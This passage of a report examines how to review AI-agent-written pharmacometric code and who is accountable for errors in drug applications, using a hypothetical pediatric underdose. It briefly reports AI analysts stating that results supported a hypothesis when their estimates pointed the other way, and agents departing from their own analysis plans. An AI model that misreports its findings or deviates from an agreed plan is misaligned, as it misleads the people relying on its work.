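| $OMEGA contains a variance | Indirectly, from the spread of simulated patients; a colleague has to read the code |
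| The rule for samples below the assay limit makes sense | Yes, but a colleague has to confirm that the script follows it |
| A failed covariance step matters | No |
| The archived script produces the submitted results | No, a colleague should rerun it |

The pharmacologist should take the predictions from NONMEM's output file, because a number in the agent's message could be wrong.

### Explanations, plans and tested parts

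Asking the agent to explain its code is the simplest aid, but a weak safeguard. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations did not improve programmers' judgment overall. Programmers judged less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and their average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 with poor explanations, compared with 3.99 with none. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw an AI's reasoning or explanation accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones. People who saw the points for and against each answer were fooled least often. Asking the agent for the strongest reasons its model could be wrong is therefore more useful.

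Such warnings have to reach someone with the knowledge to judge them. In a user study of *MUSE* (2026), a system that flags possible mistakes by data-science agents, people tended to act on warnings that came with a fix and to leave unresolved those that required knowledge of the subject. A warning that a volume looks high for an antibiotic should go to the pharmacologist, not the programmer.

A reviewer can judge a plan written before the code, such as the trace tree in Merck's study, without knowing how to program. The layout may also help. When Virk and Liu broke the AI's explanation into separate steps, eight of nine people noticed that an analysis meant to cover a range of prices had tested only one, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs. When each step also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The groups are too small to rule out chance, but more text does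 not guarantee a better review. The reviewer also has to confirm that the code follows the plan, since the agents in the eye study often failed to follow theirs.

Building scripts from tested parts leaves a person less code to read. In Zhou's pipeline, agents can add a tool to a shared library only after automatic tests and a review by another company's language model, and a human decides which tools to promote to the trusted version. The tools also set the choices that are easy to get wrong. If a template set the weight equation, for example, a reviewer would only have to check which column contains the weight and in what units.

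### A second language model as reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can read every line of every script. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed AI reviews of journal articles, describes a review that compared an article's methods with its code. The article reported 1,000 random iterations, but the code ran 68 fixed ones.

The bugs an AI reviewer finds depend heavily on the information it receives. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes tests in which Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends one step early. When AI reviewers had no specification, their detection rates for bugs that only a specialist would recognize ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Claude declared one piece of code correct in all five runs although the code interpolated interest rates by the wrong method. A reviewer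 without the analysis plan would have the same trouble judging whether an exponent of 1 on weight was correct.

The choice of reviewer also matters. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had language models review scientific programs whose correctness was known from tests. With the best framing of the task, a model from a different company flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs in at least one of eight readings. The model that had written the programs flagged about 26%. The gap may partly exist because the second model was weaker, but it is still a good reason not to rely on an agent's review of its own work.

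False alarms are the main drawback. In a single reading, the outside reviewer flagged 61.7% of faulty programs and 19.8% of correct ones. At those rates, in a submission of 200 scripts with four wrong, it would flag two or three of the wrong ones and about 39 correct ones. Zhou's reviewer was stricter. Zhou planted 65 defects in the toolkit, and 47 passed the automatic tests. The AI review caught all but one of those 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. A person who has to investigate dozens of false alarms may start to dismiss correct warnings.

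Some errors are better checked with ordinary code than by another reviewer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), a few AI analysts reported support for a hypothesis when their estimate pointed the other way. An AI auditor did not catch this consistently, but a short program that compared the signs did. Dong found that programs that trace each number to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own files, but none of the 25 that contained the same wrong result everywhere. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, so the two kinds of check work best together.

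### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in a finished analysis and counting how many they find. It should use a copy, so that no planted error can end up in a submission.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers the same way, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The marketing professionals had trouble with omissions too. A checklist for each drug, like the one Kwack and colleagues propose for covariates, would help a reviewer notice what is missing.

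Small tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 35% to 93%. With 28 of 40, it is still about 53% to 83%. The company can also use the rate to estimate how many errors remain in a real analysis. If the reviewer finds 70% of planted errors and 7 real ones, there were probably about 10 real errors, so about 3 remain.

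That estimate assumes that real errors are as hard to find as planted ones. Litvak did not count false alarms, and cautions that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. It helps to plant the kinds of errors that agents make, such as a frozen covariate or a dropped patient, and to report the detection rate for each kind, because a reviewer might find nearly every unit error but almost no missing covariates.

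Planted errors can also train reviewers. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 programming students had to find and repair small bugs inserted into working AI-written code. Many said the exercise made them more careful about checking code. The platform showed them which tests had failed, so the exercise does not measure whether they would have noticed the bugs on their own.

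### Whether expert review is enough

Drug companies have always relied on expert reviewers to catch other people's mistakes, and there is good evidence that experts notice things software does not. Reviewers for *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) examined analyses by several AI systems and found that one had run 159 statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. They also noticed that sodium and chloride had been ranked as the top markers of insulin resistance, a problem that only domain knowledge would reveal. The laboratory studies may also be too pessimistic, since their participants had little time, no colleagues and no responsibility for the outcome. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), researchers from several fields defend human oversight as one safety layer among others, whose effectiveness depends on good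 design and on whether it reduces harm.

Skeptics reply that "human in the loop" often names a step without any evidence that it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three jobs, which are preventing accidents (as a pilot does), authorizing a weapon's use, and providing data to train a model, so a company that uses the phrase has not specified what its reviewer does. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did help when people were better at the task than the AI, but people may no longer be better at much routine coding.

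The most serious objection to human review is the time it takes. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis of AI in policing, argues that careful oversight of a general-purpose AI takes the same time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. This is only partly true for pharmacometrics, because an agent can save days of modeling, and a full day of review would still take less time than that. The objection is stronger for a submission with 200 scripts, which would take 100 hours to read at half an hour each. A reviewer under deadline would be tempted to skim them.

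The two sides disagree more about what a reviewer's signature proves than about what review can do. The biomarker reviewers found serious errors, but nobody knew the total number, so their work shows that experts can catch such errors but not how many they miss. The experiments with known errors do measure miss rates, which are high even for experienced people. Expert review is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a dose when the reviewer works from calculations made in advance and the company has measured how many planted errors its reviewers find, but if neither condition is met, a signature shows only that someone looked at the model.

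## Who is accountable for AI-written code

The company that files a drug application is accountable for the results in it, whatever a reviewer's signature proves about the code. Neither US nor EU rules make an exception for work done by AI. It is harder to determine what the others involved, such as contractors and their analysts, owe one another.

### Sponsors and contractors

In the US rules for trials of new drugs (21 CFR part 312), section 312.50 makes the sponsor responsible for selecting qualified investigators, monitoring the trial and telling FDA about significant new risks. It doesn't mention data analysis or code. The closest duty is in section 312.56, which requires the sponsor to review and evaluate the evidence on safety and effectiveness as it arrives from investigators.

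Sponsors often hire a contract research organization (CRO) to run a trial or analyze its data. Section 312.52 lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its part 312 obligations to a CRO, but only in writing, and any obligation the document doesn't cover stays with the sponsor. A CRO that fails to meet a transferred obligation faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would. If the contract covers monitoring but not the population analysis, the CRO has taken on no regulatory obligation for the model, even if its analyst built it. The application to begin human trials must name the CRO and list the transferred obligations, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

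In practice, section 312.52 relieves the sponsor of much less responsibility than a literal reading suggests. It lets the sponsor transfer responsibility to the CRO only for obligations in part 312, which governs trials. A separate part governs marketing applications and makes the applicant responsible, and the applicant is usually the same company as the sponsor. Elaine Tseng, a lawyer at King & Spalding, told an industry conference that sponsors cannot shed their potential liability by delegating work (FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*).

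ICH E6(R3) is clearer about responsibility. A sponsor may hand trial activities to a service provider but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including the reliability of the data. The sponsor should assess the provider's suitability before hiring it and oversee important work that the provider subcontracts. In *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026), ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, expects sponsors to need thorough records of their decisions and reasoning, especially when they outsource. Those records may be hard to assemble. In the public survey by Finnemeyer and Phares' working group, which drew 48 responses, a fifth of respondents complained of mismatched processes and systems, made worse by silos between vendors and sponsors.

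EU law takes the same position as E6(R3). Article 71 of the Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014) allows a sponsor to delegate any of its tasks by written contract, but the sponsor remains responsible, in particular for the safety of participants and the reliability of the data. A company that runs the same trial in the EU and the US therefore has little reason to rely on the literal reading of the US rule.

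Someone with the right training also has to take responsibility for the statistics. ICH E9, the 1998 guideline on statistical principles for clinical trials, assumes that an appropriately qualified and experienced statistician is responsible for all the statistical work in a trial. The statistician need not write the code, so E9 does not rule out using an agent to write it, but someone on the team must be able to judge the program. E9 does not name an equivalent role for population models, but E6(R3) includes clinical pharmacologists among the qualified people a sponsor should use. A pharmacologist who can't read NONMEM code would still need help from a colleague who can.

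### The person who signs

A US marketing application includes Form FDA 356h. The form's instructions (FDA, 2024) require a signature from the applicant or from an attorney, agent or other authorized official. If the signer has no residence or place of business in the United States, someone there must also sign. The company names a responsible official, who certifies compliance with the applicable laws.

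FDA's *Application to Market a New Drug, Biologic, or an Antibiotic Drug* (2005), an earlier edition of the form, has the signer certify that the data and information in the submission "have been reviewed" and, to the best of the signer's knowledge, are true and accurate. The form warns that a willfully false statement is a crime.

The signer does not claim to have done the review personally. The equivalent form for animal drugs is more explicit, with the signer certifying that they personally reviewed the submission or "received assurances from qualified personnel" (FDA (2022)). Under either wording, an executive with no training in pharmacometrics can sign honestly as long as someone competent reviewed the model. If nobody did, the statement that the information "have been reviewed" is untrue for that part of the application, even if the model is correct.

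Under Article 12 of the EU's medicines directive (2001/83/EC), experts with the necessary qualifications must write and sign the detailed summaries in an application, and the company must include a short CV for each expert.

### The AI vendor

An AI vendor such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI has no regulatory duty for a control stream that its language model wrote. It would become a CRO under part 312 only if it took on a sponsor's obligation in a written agreement. Commercial terms for language models, like most software licenses, typically provide the output without any warranty that it is accurate, leave the customer to judge whether it suits the purpose, and cap damages, often at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a contractor that had spent $20,000 on a model that year could recover only about $20,000, however much a wrong label had cost. Several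 vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output, but that promise doesn't cover claims over a wrong dose.

E6(R3) defines a service provider broadly enough that a company hosting a language model might count as one. If it does, the sponsor should assess whether the company is suitable, but the sponsor's own responsibility would stay the same. FDA's draft guidance on AI makes nonbinding recommendations to sponsors and other "interested parties", which could include a vendor.

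A sponsor can negotiate for more than the vendor's standard terms, such as access to test results or notice before the vendor retires a model version. These terms help the sponsor meet its responsibilities, but FDA will still hold the sponsor accountable.

### A wrong dose for children

Suppose a sponsor hires a CRO to build the population model for the epilepsy drug in the running example. The analysis plan specifies an exponent of 0.75 on body weight, but the CRO's analyst has an agent write the control stream, and the agent uses 1. The plots look good because all 300 patients are adults. The analyst submits the model, the sponsor's pharmacologist approves the report, and the responsible official signs the application. FDA approves a dose of 14 mg for a 10 kg child, when the correct dose is 23 mg. Three years later, a hospital measures the drug in small children whose seizures have continued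 and finds an AUC of about 12 mg·h/L, compared with 20 in adults.

| Party | What it owed | What it signed | Record that would show care | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRO's analyst | A control stream that matches the plan | The CRO's quality-control form | A line-by-line comparison with the plan, and the agent's log | Little directly, unless the analyst committed fraud |
| CRO | The work in its contract, and any part 312 obligation it accepted in writing | The contract and the analysis report | Its procedure for AI-written code, and proof that the analyst followed it | Inspect it, and treat it as a sponsor for the obligations it accepted |
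| Sponsor | An accurate application and oversight of the CRO | The contract, the plan and the report | Its assessment of the CRO, and its own calculation of the AUC in a 10 kg child | Inspect it, seek a corrected label, or move to withdraw approval |
| Responsible official | A truthful certification | Form 356h | Written assurances from named reviewers | Refer a willfully false statement for prosecution |
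| AI vendor | What its terms promise | Its commercial terms | None that drug rules require | Nothing under the drug rules |

The sponsor's most urgent duty is to correct the dose, which may take a while. FDA's instructions for Form 356h classify a new or revised dose as an efficacy supplement, an application to change an approved product. FDA would probably want to approve a dose increase of more than 60% before the sponsor put it in the label. Meanwhile, the sponsor should warn doctors that 14 mg may be too little.

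A regulator could act without showing that anyone lied. US drug law allows FDA to withdraw an approval, after an opportunity for a hearing, if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. EU law likewise allows authorities to change, suspend or revoke an authorization if the information supporting it is incorrect. For an honest mistake in one age group, a regulator would be much more likely to have the label corrected than to withdraw the approval.

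Under the debarment law that GovInfo publishes, FDA can bar people convicted of crimes such as fraud or making false statements from working for drug applicants. FDA can also disqualify clinical investigators who repeatedly or deliberately break the rules, but an analyst who has never run a trial isn't one. FDA (1991) has a policy of withdrawing approvals that rest on fraudulent data, but a wrong exponent that nobody noticed isn't fraud. The case would be different if the pharmacologist had noticed the exponent and kept quiet to meet a deadline.

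Each party's accountability also depends on where the mistake began. If the sponsor's plan had specified an exponent of 1, the CRO would have delivered what it owed. If the contract required a person to check every line and the analyst skipped the check, the sponsor could sue the CRO but would still have to answer to FDA.

The records needed to settle these questions may not be kept long enough. Under section 312.57, a sponsor must keep the records that part 312 requires for two years after approval, and it is unclear whether these include an agent's log. In the example, the CRO could have deleted the log a year before the hospital took its first blood sample. The EU requires sponsors to keep a trial's master file for at least 25 years. A sponsor should write a similar period into the CRO's contract and name the prompts and logs explicitly, because without them the CRO can't show that it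 took care.

### Answering for an error and being able to know about it

The sponsor is accountable for the pediatric dose even if no one could have caught the mistake. Whether someone could have caught it matters for assigning blame, for lawsuits between the companies and for deciding what to change afterward.

In the example, a hand calculation for a 10 kg child would have exposed the error in minutes. Nobody involved could reasonably argue that the code was too hard to read.

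Suppose the agent had followed the plan and used 0.75, but children cleared this drug faster than the exponent predicts. Code review would not have revealed this. The sponsor would have the same duty to correct the label, but nobody would have neglected anything if the sponsor had justified the exponent from good evidence and told FDA how uncertain the exponent was.

The pharmacologist who signed the report without being able to read the control stream falls between these cases. If the sponsor allowed only an afternoon for the review and provided no log and no colleague who knew NONMEM, the sponsor is mostly at fault for how it staffed the work. Under E6(R3), sponsors should assign work to people qualified to do it, and naming someone as the accountable reviewer does not make that person qualified.

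### The closest enforcement case

FDA has already rejected the excuse that an AI failed to mention a requirement. In October 2025 its investigators inspected a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. When the investigators pointed out that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, the company replied that it had not known validation was required because the AI agent never mentioned it. FDA's resulting warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a section on inappropriate use of AI.

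FDA cited the company for failing to check that the documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. It did not object to the use of AI as an aid. If production resumes, any AI output used to comply with these rules must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit, which approves or rejects the company's products. FDA also states in the letter that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, regardless of their agreements.

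Companies remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including its errors and omissions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' commentary *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). An attorney quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not see the FDA's warning letter as opposition to AI.

The case is weak evidence about clinical analysis. Investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company was selling unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes, so it would surely have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. The requirement for human clearance comes from manufacturing rules, which do not cover control streams. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), the letter was the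 fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public warning letter, inspection finding or refusal to approve a drug over an AI-written clinical analysis. This is little evidence of how often such analyses go wrong, because FDA reviewers usually raise problems with a model in confidential correspondence while they assess the application, and the company corrects the code before the problem becomes public. A reviewer who finds a wrong exponent also has no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

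### Does the signature become a formality?

If nobody in the company understands the code, the signature on the application seems to certify nothing. The official who signs relies on the pharmacologist, who relies on the CRO's report, which is based on the work of an analyst who relied on the agent's message that the model had converged. Everyone in this chain has signed something without checking the model's exponent against the plan.

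The usual reply is that companies have always signed for work that no single person checked. According to eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, an application for a new drug generally contains five or six technical sections, plus tables of patient data and case report forms. No executive understands the chemistry, the animal studies and the statistics well enough to check them all. The company instead relies on a quality system of written procedures, trained staff, recorded checks and audits, and its signature means that this system worked as intended.

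The reply is right about the executive, but it depends on at least one person understanding each part of the application. A chemist has checked the chemistry and a toxicologist the animal studies, even if neither could check the other's work. An AI-written model may have no such person even when every procedure was followed, because the forms can all be complete when the agent has read the code and no human expert has. Purolea's paperwork went wrong in much the same way.

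People also trust a quality system because of its track record, and companies built their systems around human programmers. A company would have to test its system, for example by planting errors in code, before claiming that it covers AI-written code.

The signature regains most of its meaning if each person signs for something specific. For example, a reviewer could sign the statement "I calculated from the plan that 23 mg should give a 10 kg child an AUC of 19.8, and the archived control stream gives 19.8." Someone can check three years later whether that is true, whereas "I have reviewed the model" is too vague to check. The reviewer does not need to read the code to sign for the calculation. A colleague who does read it can sign a separate statement that every equation matches the plan.

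### Telling the regulator that AI wrote the code

No US form has a question about whether AI wrote an analysis. Form 356h has yes-or-no questions about new pediatric labeling, data from digital health devices and real-world evidence, which comes from sources such as medical records. FDA's list of changes to the form shows that the agency added the last two over successive revisions, so it could add one about AI easily enough.

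A sponsor may still have to disclose the use of AI, because the description of model development expected under M15 would be incomplete without the agent's part. Sponsors would be expected to disclose more under FDA's draft guidance on AI, if it covers coding agents at all.

The argument against a general duty to disclose AI use is that regulators should judge the code, whoever wrote it. A wrong exponent does the same harm whether it comes from a person or an agent, and sponsors have never had to report which programmers were trainees. Nearly every sponsor would soon tick a disclosure box, so FDA would learn nothing from it. If reviewers treated AI-written code with more suspicion, some companies might also claim that their staff had written an agent's code.

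The argument for disclosure is that knowing who or what wrote the code helps a reviewer decide where to look. If the reviewer knows that one language model wrote both the production and QC programs, a perfect match between them is much less reassuring. Agents also seem to make some mistakes that people rarely make, such as adding a variable that their own plan excludes. And unless sponsors report which analyses agents wrote, FDA can't learn how often those analyses fail.

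A few sentences in the analysis report would record this better than a tick box. They could state what the agent decided, what a person decided, and who checked the result and how. They are unnecessary for low-risk work, such as choosing sampling times for an internal study.

Disclosure from the CRO to the sponsor matters more and needs no new regulation. A sponsor that believes a person wrote the control stream may accept a second AI-written program as an independent check. The contract should therefore require the CRO to report any use of AI in the analysis, including by subcontractors, and to hand over the logs.

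### What FDA's own analysis settles

FDA reviewers can rerun the submitted files to confirm that they produced the reported results, but in the example a rerun would have reproduced the wrong 14 mg dose.

Reviewers would be more likely to find the error if they wrote their own model instead of adapting the sponsor's control stream, then compared the two models' predictions for a small child.

In Europe, assessors have traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses. In 2022, EMA began a pilot in which assessors work with individual patient data from some applications.

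Regulators may also come to miss the same errors as the industry. FDA's drug center expects generative AI to lead more of its staff, including non-technical staff, to use AI. If a reviewer uses a language model to check a control stream that a similar model wrote, both models may overlook the same mistake.

Approval does not move responsibility to the agency. The company in the example could not defend the 14 mg dose by pointing out that FDA had reproduced it, because FDA relied on the company's certification that the information was true.
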